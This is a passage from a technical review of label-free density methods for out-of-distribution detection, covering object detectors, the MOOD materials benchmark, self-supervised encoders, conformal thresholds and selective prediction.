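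Users who can train an ensemble of networks can instead detect failures from the agreement between the networks' masks. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) measured this agreement with pairwise Dice scores and found that it consistently detected failures better than the other methods tested.

### Densities for object detectors

Many object detectors work in two stages. The first proposes regions that may contain an object. The second computes a feature vector for each region and classifies it as one of the known classes or as background. The class-conditional detector can be applied directly to these feature vectors. The user matches each proposed region to the annotated box it overlaps most, groups the regions by class, and fits the class means and a shared covariance. The score for a new box is its distance to the nearest mean, or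 to the mean of its predicted class.

The label-free version fits one density to all box features. A global Gaussian is riskier here than for whole images, because a box usually contains one object and its features are not averaged over several classes. An unknown vehicle with features midway between those of cars and buses could look normal, like the midpoint in the earlier two-class example. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem and needs no class labels, although finding the training boxes requires box annotations or the detector's own proposals.

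A user can also ignore the boxes and score the whole image, as Keser and colleagues did with features from the object detector Grounding DINO. The best density in their tests varied with the encoder, so a user would need to compare densities on their own features.

Background regions, which include walls, trees, empty road and any object that the annotators ignored, have no class of their own. If the user leaves them out of the density, ordinary background looks anomalous, which matters whenever the detector mistakes background for an object. Fitting a Gaussian to the background creates the opposite problem, because the Gaussian must be broad and can make unknown objects look normal. Suppose the background and the nearest known class have the same mean, with variances of 9 and 1 in each of ten directions, and an unknown object deviates from that mean by 3 in each direction. Its squared Mahalanobis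 distance is 90 from the known class but only 10 from the background, the same as a typical member of the known class has from its own class. Including the log-determinant, as a proper density does, raises the background score to $10+10\log 9\approx 32$, which is still far below 90.

Several clusters describe the background more closely than one broad Gaussian. But if the training images contain unannotated objects of the "unknown" kind, an accurate background density will be high for them, and they will count as normal. This is correct for OOD detection, since the network was trained on images of such objects, but it is of little use for flagging every object without a known class.

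A box score also can't flag an object if the detector proposes no box for it. If the first stage proposes regions for 60% of unknown objects and the density flags 95% of those, the system catches only 57%. An AUROC computed over proposed boxes doesn't include this loss, so an evaluation should also count missed objects. Scoring every position of the feature map, as in segmentation, can reveal unfamiliar areas between the boxes. But the varied background is still a problem, and a tiny object may barely affect a coarse feature map.

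### When pixel or box labels are enough

The user does not need a separate label-free density if the labels describe the units to be scored, the classes cover the background, and each class has enough independent examples and is compact enough for its model. The user can then fit the class densities and add them up to get a marginal density if needed. If a class contains several clumps, as in the Dutch aerial scans, the user can split it into clusters and keep the labels.

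If the original annotations are no longer available, the trained network's predictions on the training images can replace the labels. The network has learned from these images, so most of its predictions should be correct and the class means will change little. The covariances are more sensitive to the remaining errors, particularly for rare classes.

Decisions about whole images still need a marginal density, even when pixel and box labels are available. A scan from a new machine may differ slightly everywhere without any pixel looking unusual for its class. Averaging over the image preserves this small shift while cancelling much of the variation between pixels. A system that must detect both new scanners and small unfamiliar objects therefore needs an image score as well as a pixel or box score, each with its own threshold.

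## Regression networks and self-supervised encoders

The two 2026 studies mentioned at the start both tested encoders trained without classes, but they reached opposite results. Detectors barely beat chance on Yu and colleagues' materials networks, while Barkley and colleagues found that a global Gaussian worked well with a large self-supervised encoder, even on near-OOD inputs. Neither study ran a class-conditional detector on the same features, so neither directly measures how much the lack of class labels hurts detection.

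### The MOOD materials benchmark

Yu and colleagues' benchmark, MOOD, uses graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours. It trains four architectures, with 64 to 256 features each, on five regression tasks. The targets are refractive index, shear modulus (resistance to changes of shape), bulk modulus (resistance to compression), the formation energy of perovskites (a family of crystal structures) and the highest vibration frequency.

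For each task, 15 rules split the materials in two, for example by whether they contain oxygen or have a cubic lattice. The larger group is in-distribution and the smaller one OOD, and each network trains only on the larger group. Excluding splits with fewer than 50 OOD materials leaves 264 combinations of task, network and split. The table shows seven of the 15 detectors.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Settings with AUROC above 0.55 |
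|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the closest training material | 0.531 | 13.5% |
| Normalising flow | 0.520 | 9.0% |
| Kernel density | 0.518 | 10.2% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.513 | 8.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.512 | 10.4% |
| Global Gaussian, large activations capped | 0.512 | 8.0% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.496 | 7.4% |

The mixture, with up to 128 components, beat the single Gaussian by only 0.001, so having a single peak is not the main problem here. On two of the tasks, Yu and colleagues also tried three ways of splitting the data taken from earlier work, but a Mahalanobis detector and nearest neighbours still reached only 0.498 to 0.547.

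### Supervised probes

A detector can fail because it misses a difference between in-distribution and OOD features, or because the features contain no such difference. To tell these cases apart, Yu and colleagues train a supervised probe, a small classifier, on features labelled as in-distribution or OOD. They measure its AUROC using five-fold cross-validation over the materials. Because the probe needs OOD labels, it can help diagnose a detector's failure but can't be used as a detector itself.

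If the probe does well but the detectors do badly, a better detector might help. Yu and colleagues call this a method bottleneck. If the probe also does badly, they conclude that the encoder has discarded the difference, and call this an encoder bottleneck.

| Task | Linear probe | Mean of 15 detectors | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 |
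| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Perovskite formation energy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Vibration frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 |

They classify the first two tasks as method bottlenecks because the probe scores at least 0.55 and beats the average detector by at least 0.05. The probe beats cosine similarity, the best detector overall, by only 0.03 to 0.04, which would not meet the 0.05 threshold.

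The averages also hide large differences between splits. Yu and colleagues compared each probe with 100 probes trained on shuffled labels. At the 1% significance level, the real probe did better in only 16 of 56 settings for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus. Some of these probes were nearly perfect, mostly on splits by oxygen or halogen content. In most of the other settings, there was little evidence of a difference that a better detector could find, so "method bottleneck" describes only a minority of splits.

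As in the earlier high-dimensional simulations, a density can miss a difference along one direction because the others add noise. If OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 3 along one of 256 independent features of variance 1, a global Gaussian has an AUROC of about 0.61. A probe that has learned which feature to use reaches 0.98, but a label-free detector cannot learn this from in-distribution data alone.

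A linear probe can miss differences too. If normal inputs lie near 0 along some feature and OOD inputs lie at both −5 and 5, no single cut-off separates them, though distance from the mean would. To check for this, Yu and colleagues also trained a small neural network as a probe. Its AUROC differed from the linear probe's by only 0.023 on average. For vibration frequency, the average test set had just 98 materials per group, so a probe might also miss a subtle difference there.

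### Detection and growth in prediction error

Detection worked better where the networks' predictions got worse. In 153 of the 264 settings, the mean absolute error was higher on OOD materials than on in-distribution ones. Within those settings, Yu and colleagues fitted a straight line relating each detector's AUROC to

$$\log_{10}\frac{\text{error on OOD materials}}{\text{error on in-distribution materials}}.$$

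For cosine similarity, the slope was 0.60, so doubling the error ratio was associated with an AUROC about 0.18 higher, and the linear fit explained 45% of the variation. For the Gaussian mixture, the slope was 0.31 and the fit explained 21%. Users can't apply this relationship in advance because calculating the error ratio requires the true properties of the OOD materials.

The scores were also somewhat better at finding bad predictions than at finding OOD materials. Yu and colleagues rejected the materials with the highest anomaly scores and measured the error on the rest. On a scale from 0 for random rejection to 1 for rejecting the worst predictions first, the eight detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. This is far from reliable, but it shows that a score with near-chance AUROC can still help select predictions.

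### Whether the encoders really discarded the shift

Yu and colleagues explain the encoder bottlenecks by the physics of each target. Refractive index depends heavily on which elements are present, so the network has to represent them. Bulk modulus depends mostly on average bond stiffness and density, so the network can predict it without representing the elements.

Research on other regression networks makes this plausible. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found that features in the later layers can vary in only about as many directions as there are values to predict for each input, which is one for a network that estimates age from a photograph. The collapse required weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) reports the same collapse in the last layer and shows that it does not occur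 without regularisation. According to *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), collapsed features can have fewer degrees of freedom than the targets. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether their graph networks had collapsed.

But collapse alone cannot explain why a probe performs at chance. Even a fully collapsed network keeps the direction that encodes its prediction, so a probe should beat chance whenever the two groups differ in the target. Halides are typically much softer than nitrides and carbides, so features that predict bulk modulus should separate at least some of the chemical groups. Yet on the three encoder-bottlenecked tasks, probes performed at chance on average, and none scored above 0.629.

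The prediction errors are also puzzling. The next table gives them for ALIGNN, one of the four networks, on the logarithmic scale of the two targets. Both tasks have 10,987 materials and use the same splitting rules.

| Split | Shear, in-distribution | Shear, OOD | Bulk, in-distribution | Bulk, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a halogen | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| Contains oxygen | 0.071 | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
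| Cubic lattice | 0.068 | 0.119 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| High symmetry | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.063 | 0.064 |

Splitting by halogen content nearly quadrupled the error for shear modulus but left it unchanged for bulk modulus. Dividing the materials at random would also leave errors unchanged and probes at chance.

There are also inconsistencies between splits. The published definitions of "cubic" and "high symmetry" both select crystals with space-group numbers from 195 to 230, but the shear-modulus error rose by three quarters under one and fell slightly under the other. For perovskites, two of the four networks had the same errors to four decimal places whether the data were split by nitrogen or by oxygen.

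These irregularities could come from a fault in how the splits were built or recorded. But Yu and colleagues found that the groups in the encoder-bottlenecked tasks can differ substantially in chemical composition, which random groups would not. They have released the splits and features, so others can check for a fault. Until someone does, the encoder bottlenecks are weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of settings.

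### What MOOD implies about missing labels

MOOD includes no class-conditional detector. It cites Lee and colleagues' method for its Gaussian mixture but chooses the components without labels, and its other Mahalanobis score uses a single Gaussian. One could create classes by grouping the materials by chemical family or dividing the target into ranges, then fit one Gaussian to each class. Without such a comparison, the poor results cannot be attributed to missing labels.

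Where the probes fail, using labels to fit the density but not to train the encoder would probably not have helped, because the features would be the same.

### Large self-supervised encoders

Barkley and colleagues freeze each encoder's weights and fit the detectors to unlabelled in-distribution features. Their main image encoder is DINOv3, in three sizes, from which they take the summary token, a single vector that represents the whole image. The table gives AUROCs for the global Gaussian and for ReSCOPED, a detector based on the shape of the density near an input. The ImageNet-200 column averages two sets of near-OOD photographs.

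| Encoder size and detector | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, global Gaussian | 0.864 | 0.707 | 0.997 |
| Small, ReSCOPED | 0.864 | 0.614 | 0.994 |
| Base, global Gaussian | 0.923 | 0.797 | 0.990 |
| Base, ReSCOPED | 0.919 | 0.834 | 0.968 |
| Large, global Gaussian | 0.970 | 0.887 | 0.983 |
| Large, ReSCOPED | 0.969 | 0.882 | 0.969 |

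On both near-OOD tasks, a larger encoder helped far more than a more elaborate detector. As the encoder grew, the gap between the two detectors shrank from 0.093 to 0.005 on ImageNet-200, while on CIFAR-100 there was hardly any gap at any size. House numbers became slightly harder to detect as the encoder grew, so a larger encoder does not help with every shift.

For comparison, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports a near-OOD AUROC of 0.619 on ImageNet-200 for the class-conditional Mahalanobis score, using a ResNet-18 trained with that dataset's labels. The label-free result of 0.887 is much higher, but DINOv3 is a much larger encoder trained on far more data. Barkley and colleagues could have isolated the effect of labels by fitting class means to the DINOv3 features, since CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 both have labels.

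They also tested the global Gaussian on four vision transformers of the same size, again with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

| Encoder | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.895 | 0.761 |
| DINOv2 | 0.952 | 0.829 |
| DINOv3 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| Classifier trained with labels | 0.869 | 0.942 |

All three self-supervised encoders beat the classifier on CIFAR-100, but two did worse than it on house numbers. DINOv3 also did worse than DINOv2 on CIFAR-100. These encoders differ in both training data and training method, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

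### How ReSCOPED works

ReSCOPED checks whether the density around an input has the shape typical around training inputs. It uses the gradient of the log density, $s(z)=\nabla_z\log p(z)$, which points towards denser regions. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a small diffusion model on the in-distribution features. This takes about two minutes.
2. For a new input, use the model to estimate $s(z)$ at a fixed, small noise level $\sigma$.
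3. Estimate the curvature, $-\operatorname{tr}\nabla_z s(z)$, from how $s$ changes along a random direction. This avoids computing the full matrix of derivatives.
4. Divide the squared length of the gradient by the curvature:

$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{tr}\nabla_z s(z)}.$$

5. Fit a one-dimensional kernel density to the values of $T$ for the training inputs, and flag a new input if its value is improbable.

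For a standard Gaussian with $d$ features, $s(z)=-z$ and the curvature is $d$, so $T(z)=\lVert z\rVert^2/d$, which is close to 1 for typical inputs. An input exactly at the centre has $T=0$, so ReSCOPED flags it as unusual, even though the density is highest there and the global Gaussian gives it the lowest possible anomaly score.

A Gaussian with unequal variances shows the role of the noise. If $y_j$ is the deviation along direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ the variance there, then

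$$T(z)=\frac{\sum_j y_j^2/(\lambda_j+\sigma^2)^2}{\sum_j 1/(\lambda_j+\sigma^2)}.$$

The squared denominator gives low-variance directions even more relative weight than the Mahalanobis distance does. Adding $\sigma^2$ limits that weight, much as shrinkage does for a covariance. Too little noise lets tiny variations dominate the score, and too much makes the score weight all directions equally. Barkley and colleagues found that a broad range of noise levels worked well across 59 combinations of encoder and task. They used OOD data to choose the level, testing house numbers against photographs of faces, and then kept it fixed.

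ReSCOPED adds only about 5.4 milliseconds per prompt with the language model Qwen3-4B, so a system could reject an unfamiliar prompt before generating an answer. The global Gaussian needs even less computation and performed about as well with the largest encoders.

### Text encoders and the BERT baseline

For text, Barkley and colleagues compared BERT, an encoder from 2018, with three sizes of Qwen3 on two datasets. CLINC150 contains 150 categories of requests to a digital assistant, with unsupported requests as the OOD inputs. For SST, film reviews are in-distribution and text from four other collections is OOD.

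Their table of results also includes a BERT baseline from *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2021). Xu and colleagues discarded the category and sentiment labels and fitted one global Gaussian, with a single mean and covariance, to each of BERT's 12 layers. They then combined the 12 distances with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data. The baseline is therefore not class-conditional, although Barkley and colleagues describe it that way, and an improvement over it doesn't show whether labels help.

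| Encoder | Detector | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Twelve layer distances | 0.767 | 0.933 |
| RoBERTa | Twelve layer distances | 0.786 | 0.998 |
| BERT | Global Gaussian | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| BERT | ReSCOPED | 0.815 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Global Gaussian | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | ReSCOPED | 0.856 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-4B | Global Gaussian | 0.903 | 0.951 |
| Qwen3-4B | ReSCOPED | 0.900 | 0.949 |

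On CLINC150, the global Gaussian improved steadily with newer and larger encoders, but on SST it did slightly worse with Qwen3-4B than with BERT. The best SST result comes from Xu and colleagues' method with RoBERTa, which is much like BERT but trained on more text, so large encoders are not necessary for every shift. Barkley and colleagues leave RoBERTa out of their comparison.

Both BERT methods in the table average the activations over tokens, but Barkley and colleagues use a single vector per text while Xu and colleagues use all the layers. The choice of layer and the way tokens are combined can greatly affect detection. When Xu and colleagues applied the support vector machine directly to BERT's features on SST, the top layer gave an AUROC of 0.927 with the summary token and 0.817 with the token average. The token average from the ninth layer gave only 0.507. On CLINC150, the token average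 worked best with the bottom layer, but its AUROC was only 0.646.

Class labels can still help considerably on CLINC150. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned encoders to recognise the 150 categories and then used the class-conditional score. This gave an AUROC of 0.973 with BERT and 0.984 with RoBERTa, compared with 0.903 for Qwen3-4B without labels. Barkley and colleagues say their detectors rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels, but the fine-tuned text baselines they compared against did not use class labels.

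Most of the benefit seems to come from training the encoder with labels. Podolskiy and colleagues found little difference between the class-conditional and global Mahalanobis distances on the fine-tuned encoders. That fits the earlier derivation, since 150 class means can vary in at most 149 of BERT's 768 directions. The global distance also degraded less when they reduced the training data.

### Possible reasons for the opposite results

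The most obvious difference between the two studies is the training objective. A materials network needs to keep only what helps predict one number. DINOv3 learns to give matching features to different views of an image, and a language model learns to predict text, so both are likely to keep much more of the content. But self-supervised training also discards information, such as the image corruptions that Bhuyan's DINOv2 density mostly missed. Detection depends on whether the objective preserves the difference that separates the OOD inputs. Neither study tested this by training the same architecture on the same data with different objectives.

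The amount and breadth of the training data differ just as much. DINOv3 was trained on 1.689 billion images, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), while the MOOD datasets contain between 1,265 and 18,928 materials. DINOv3's training data very likely included many pictures resembling both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so only the density was fitted without images like those in CIFAR-100. In MOOD, the encoder's training data excludes the OOD group as well. An encoder trained on data resembling both groups has a better chance of giving them different features. Podolskiy and colleagues suggest that broader training data explains why RoBERTa beat BERT, but the two encoders differ in other ways too.

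The evidence for encoder size is stronger, at least for DINOv3. According to *UltraBench 2*, the smaller versions were all distilled from one model with 7 billion parameters, meaning that they learned to imitate it. Barkley and colleagues' comparison of the three sizes therefore varies the size of the distilled network but not the source model. The larger versions also produce more features per image, which could account for part of the gain. The MOOD results give no sign that longer feature vectors would have been enough to produce it on their own. ALIGNN has four times as many features as SchNet, yet its average probe score for refractive index was 0.612, compared with 0.596 for SchNet.

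The kinds of shift are not comparable either. CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 in what the pictures show, and image encoders are good at representing that. Many of MOOD's splits separate materials that the network predicts equally well, and some of the OOD groups may not be unusual. Yu and colleagues note that highly symmetric crystals can lie close to the centre of the training data. Scoring such crystals as normal is correct as a density estimate but counts as a failure on the benchmark.

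Two experiments would help decide between these explanations. The first is to run the MOOD splits, once they have been checked, through an encoder pretrained on a broad collection of materials. This would test whether the pretraining objective and the breadth of the data matter as much as they appear to. The second is to fit class-conditional and global Gaussians to the same frozen DINOv3 features, which would show how much labels still add when the encoder is good.

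## Testing a label-free detector before relying on it

The best density has varied with the encoder and the kind of shift, so a published AUROC is a weak guide to how well a detector will work on a new system. Users need to test the detector on their own network and data.

1. Set aside in-distribution inputs that neither the network nor the density has seen. Use one part to set the threshold and the other to measure false alarms. Keep related inputs together, so that no patient or video appears in more than one part.
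2. Collect OOD inputs that match the failures the system is likely to meet. For a hospital, near-OOD inputs could be scans from a different scanner, and far-OOD inputs could be scans of another body part.
3. Fit a global Gaussian, a nearest-neighbour score and a clustered model to the same features.
4. If some training inputs have class labels, fit both a class-conditional score and a global Gaussian to that subset alone.
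5. Choose the layer, the number of neighbours and the number of clusters using some of the OOD sets, and report results on the others.

If the neighbour score and the clustered model both clearly beat the global Gaussian, the Gaussian's single peak is probably the problem. If all three fail, a supervised probe can test whether the features contain any information that separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. Step 4 uses the same subset for both scores because the global Gaussian would otherwise have the advantage of more data. If the two scores perform equally well in this comparison, labelling the remaining inputs is unlikely to help.

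Small test sets can't reliably distinguish detectors with similar AUROCs. With 50 normal and 50 OOD scans, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04.

### Why thresholds should come from held-out scores

If the features are exactly Gaussian, with a known mean and covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, where $d$ is the number of features. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, who fitted one Gaussian to ImageNet classifiers' features of normal images, use this to set a threshold for any desired false-alarm rate $\alpha$:

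$$t^2=F_d^{-1}(1-\alpha),$$

where $F_d$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution. For 512 features and a 5% false-alarm rate, this gives a squared distance of 566. The method needs no held-out data, which makes it attractive when normal data are scarce.

In practice, though, the mean and covariance are estimates. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) notes that the distances of the inputs used in the fit follow a rescaled beta distribution instead. New inputs lie farther out on average, as shown earlier, and their distances follow a rescaled F distribution. The table shows the resulting false-alarm rates for a nominal 5% threshold, assuming perfectly Gaussian features and no regularisation.

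| Training inputs | 512 features | 2,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54% | nearly 100% |
| 20,000 | 12% | 95% |
| 50,000 | 7% | 37% |

Real features also depart from a Gaussian distribution, for example in the feature lengths that Müller and Hein measured. This can raise or lower the false-alarm rate. In the earlier two-class example, the chi-squared threshold flags only about 3% of normal inputs, even with the true mean and covariance.

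Held-out scores avoid these assumptions. Given $n$ held-out normal inputs, the p-value of a new input is

$$p(z)=\frac{1+\text{number of held-out scores}\ge s(z)}{n+1},$$

and the detector flags the input if $p(z)\le\alpha$. This works for any anomaly score, including a neighbour distance. If new normal inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ on average over possible held-out sets.

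However, a user has only one held-out set, and it may be unrepresentative. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the actual false-alarm rate varies between held-out sets. The rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With a 5% target and 99 held-out inputs, the actual rate is between 2% and 9% for nine out of ten held-out sets. With 999 inputs, the range narrows to about 4–6%.

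*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the same distribution to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below a limit with a stated confidence. With 999 held-out inputs, flagging only inputs that score above the 41st highest held-out score, instead of the 50th, gives 90% confidence that the rate stays below 5%.

These calculations assume that the held-out inputs are independent, but neighbouring video frames or patches of one scan are not. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) deals with this by calibrating over whole trajectories rather than individual steps. Its guarantee, like that of any threshold set this way, covers only in-distribution data, so it limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector catches OOD inputs. The guarantee also fails if the incoming normal data drift away from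 the held-out data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so a hospital that updates its scanner software should recheck the threshold.

### False alarms when OOD inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector flags 495 of the 9,900 normal inputs. If it also catches 80 of the OOD inputs, it raises 575 alarms, about 14% of which are correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% leaves 99 false alarms. If the detector then catches 60 OOD inputs, about 38% of its alarms are correct, but it misses 40 OOD inputs instead of 20.

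AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, add that much of the AUROC comes from thresholds that would reject too many normal scans to be useful.

A user who cares mainly about wasted reviews can instead limit the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share, on average over held-out sets, when the p-values come from held-out scores. For $m$ inputs and a target share $q$, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values.

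With the 10,000 inputs and a target of 20%, the detector can flag 100 inputs only if all their p-values are at most 0.002. About 20 normal inputs will have p-values that low by chance, so the other 80 alarms must come from OOD inputs that score higher than 99.8% of normal ones. With fewer than 499 held-out inputs, no p-value can be as low as 0.002.

Pooling p-values can test whether a whole batch, such as a month of scans, has shifted. But the p-values all depend on the same held-out set, so they tend to be too low or too high together. Bates and colleagues show that this makes Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, raise too many false alarms. With a large held-out set and a batch three times its size, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of 20.5%. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction.

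### When the OOD test set contains a familiar class

A common way to build a near-OOD set is to designate one of the known classes as OOD. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, shows how this can go wrong. The test used scanned documents with memos as the OOD class, but the network had been trained on memos and the detector's density had been fitted to them, so the detector correctly scored them as in-distribution.

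The detector switches off random sets of a network's attention heads, summarises the resulting changes in the features as 77 numbers, and fits one Gaussian to the numbers from normal documents. The supervised probe uses the same 77 numbers, while the other two scores use the network's features. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five training runs.

| Score | Memos in training and fit | Memos removed from both |
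|---|---|---|
| Gaussian on the 77 numbers | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance on features | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours on features | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Supervised probe | 1.000 | 0.985 |

A single training run might not have revealed the error. With memos wrongly included, the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.306 to 0.722.

The correction, called leave-class-out, has four steps.

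1. Delete one class from the training data.
2. Retrain the network without it.
3. Fit the density and set the threshold using only the remaining classes.
4. Use the deleted class as the OOD set, then repeat with other classes.

Balachandran did this for four document classes and also applied the protocol to newsgroup posts, retraining 35 networks in all. For a task without classes, a user could leave out the data from one hospital, camera or family of materials. If the encoder was pretrained on broad data, retraining only its last stage does not make the left-out group entirely new to it.

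Another check takes less compute because it doesn't require retraining. Balachandran suspects a mistake of this kind when a supervised probe has an AUROC of at least 0.95 but neither the Mahalanobis nor the neighbour score reaches 0.65. On image networks, this rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate mistakes and wrongly flagged one of 32 correct test sets. These 52 cases came from only four trained networks, so the error rates are less certain than they look.

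The rule flagged only one of 24 standard image benchmarks, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, which is simply a hard pair. The mistake therefore does not seem to be common in these benchmarks.

If a result looks suspicious, the user can refit the density without the designated class and leave the network unchanged. In the 20 deliberate mistakes, refitting raised the better of the two scores from a range of 0.25–0.78 to a range of 0.81–1.00. Such a rise is good evidence of the mistake, but the new scores are not fair estimates for an unseen class, because the network has still learned to separate the designated class from the others.

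### What in-distribution data cannot reveal

Even with correct test sets, label-free detectors usually did worse than the supervised probe. The next table compares them on the same network features, using the better of the Mahalanobis and neighbour scores. Each class in the table was absent from training.

| Held-out class | Supervised probe | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: memos | 0.988 | 0.944 |
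| Documents: CVs | 0.992 | 0.886 |
| Newsgroups: guns | 0.918 | 0.804 |
| Newsgroups: items for sale | 0.939 | 0.704 |
| Newsgroups: Mac hardware | 0.910 | 0.574 |

Balachandran explains the gap by considering OOD features that have the same covariance $\Sigma$ as the normal features but a mean shifted by $\Delta$. The AUROC of the global Gaussian then depends only on the length $\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\rVert$. Rescaling by the covariance turns the normal features into a round cloud, so shifts of the same length affect the distances equally, whatever their direction. A supervised probe avoids this limit by learning the direction of the shift, as in the earlier example with 256 features.

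A detector fitted only to in-distribution data is the same whatever direction the future shift takes, so it cannot adapt to that direction. This is true of any density, but only the rescaled distance treats all directions equally. Euclidean distance, for example, is more sensitive to a shift of a given rescaled size along a high-variance direction. A user who knows what shifts to expect can therefore choose a more suitable score, encoder or background density.

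These results come from a single study by one independent author and need replication. Balachandran retracts a claim from an earlier version that the gap between probe and detectors grows as OOD inputs get closer to the training data. The reported correlation was −0.79, but the measure of closeness was itself a detector's AUROC, which made the comparison circular. With an independent measure of the difference between datasets, the correlation was −0.035.

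### Whether an OOD alarm predicts a task error

Users of segmentation and regression networks often care more about whether an output is wrong than whether the input is unfamiliar, and the earlier driving scenes showed that the two can differ. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), tumour segmentation on MRI scans had a mean Dice score of 0.92 on normal scans, 0.91 on scans with simulated patient movement and 0.57 on scans with added noise. Most alarms about movement would therefore be unnecessary.

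*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* tested the global Gaussian of González and colleagues. The Gaussian ranked first at detecting OOD scans on most datasets but was not among the best methods at detecting bad segmentations. The segmentation network failed on some scans even in a kidney tumour dataset with no deliberate shift.

Selective prediction, the approach behind the prostate results of Joham and colleagues, measures what users gain by rejecting the inputs with the highest anomaly scores. If input $i$ has score $s_i$ and task error $r_i$, such as one minus its Dice score, the average error among inputs accepted at threshold $t$ is

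$$R(t)=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,\mathbf 1[s_i\le t]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[s_i\le t]}.$$

Coverage is the share of inputs accepted. Plotting $R$ against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under this curve averages the error over all thresholds, so a smaller area is better. Random rejection gives an area equal to the overall average error.

This measure accounts for the size of the errors. Suppose four segmentations have errors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Ranking them perfectly gives an average of 0.335 over the four coverage levels. Swapping the first two raises this to 0.435, while swapping the last two raises it only to 0.336. A rank correlation would penalise both swaps equally, although only the first would make a user trust a much worse segmentation.

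Detectors can rank in opposite orders on the two goals. Vasiliuk and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of normal scans, then measured how far the Dice score of accepted OOD scans fell below the average for normal scans. They call this the expected performance drop and count a rejected scan as a drop of zero. The table shows results averaged over six shifts in MRI scans.

| Detector | AUROC | Expected performance drop |
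|---|---|---|
| Image brightness histogram | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| G-ODIN, based on network confidence | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Entropy of class probabilities | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| No detector | – | 0.05 |

Entropy was worse than chance at recognising OOD scans, but it accepted the ones that the network segmented well. G-ODIN did slightly worse than using no detector, probably because it requires changes to the network that can affect segmentation.

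This measure does not penalize a detector for rejecting a well-segmented OOD scan, so evaluations should also report the share of scans rejected. An advantage of the measure is that it also reflects improvements in the robustness of the network itself. In the CT experiments, a network trained with additional image alterations and used without any detector produced the fewest false findings.

The test data should mix normal and OOD inputs in realistic proportions. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that most evaluations treat the two separately, although a deployed system receives both. If half the test inputs are OOD but only 1% of inputs in deployment are, a score that only recognises OOD inputs will look far better at preventing errors than it is.

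A trivial rule is also a useful baseline. *Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) includes one for a network that simulates electrically conducting fluids step by step, with errors that tend to grow over time. Rejecting the 20% of predictions with the highest estimated error reduced the average error by 15%, whereas rejecting the latest steps reduced it by 5%. Readers need the second number to tell how much of the gain came from avoiding long simulations.

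If a team can review only a fixed number of outputs, a detector's performance at that number matters more than the full curve. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) measures the share of all errors that end up in the review queue. A team that can check 200 of 10,000 segmentations could compare the global Gaussian with the network's own entropy by counting the bad segmentations that each ranks in its top 200.
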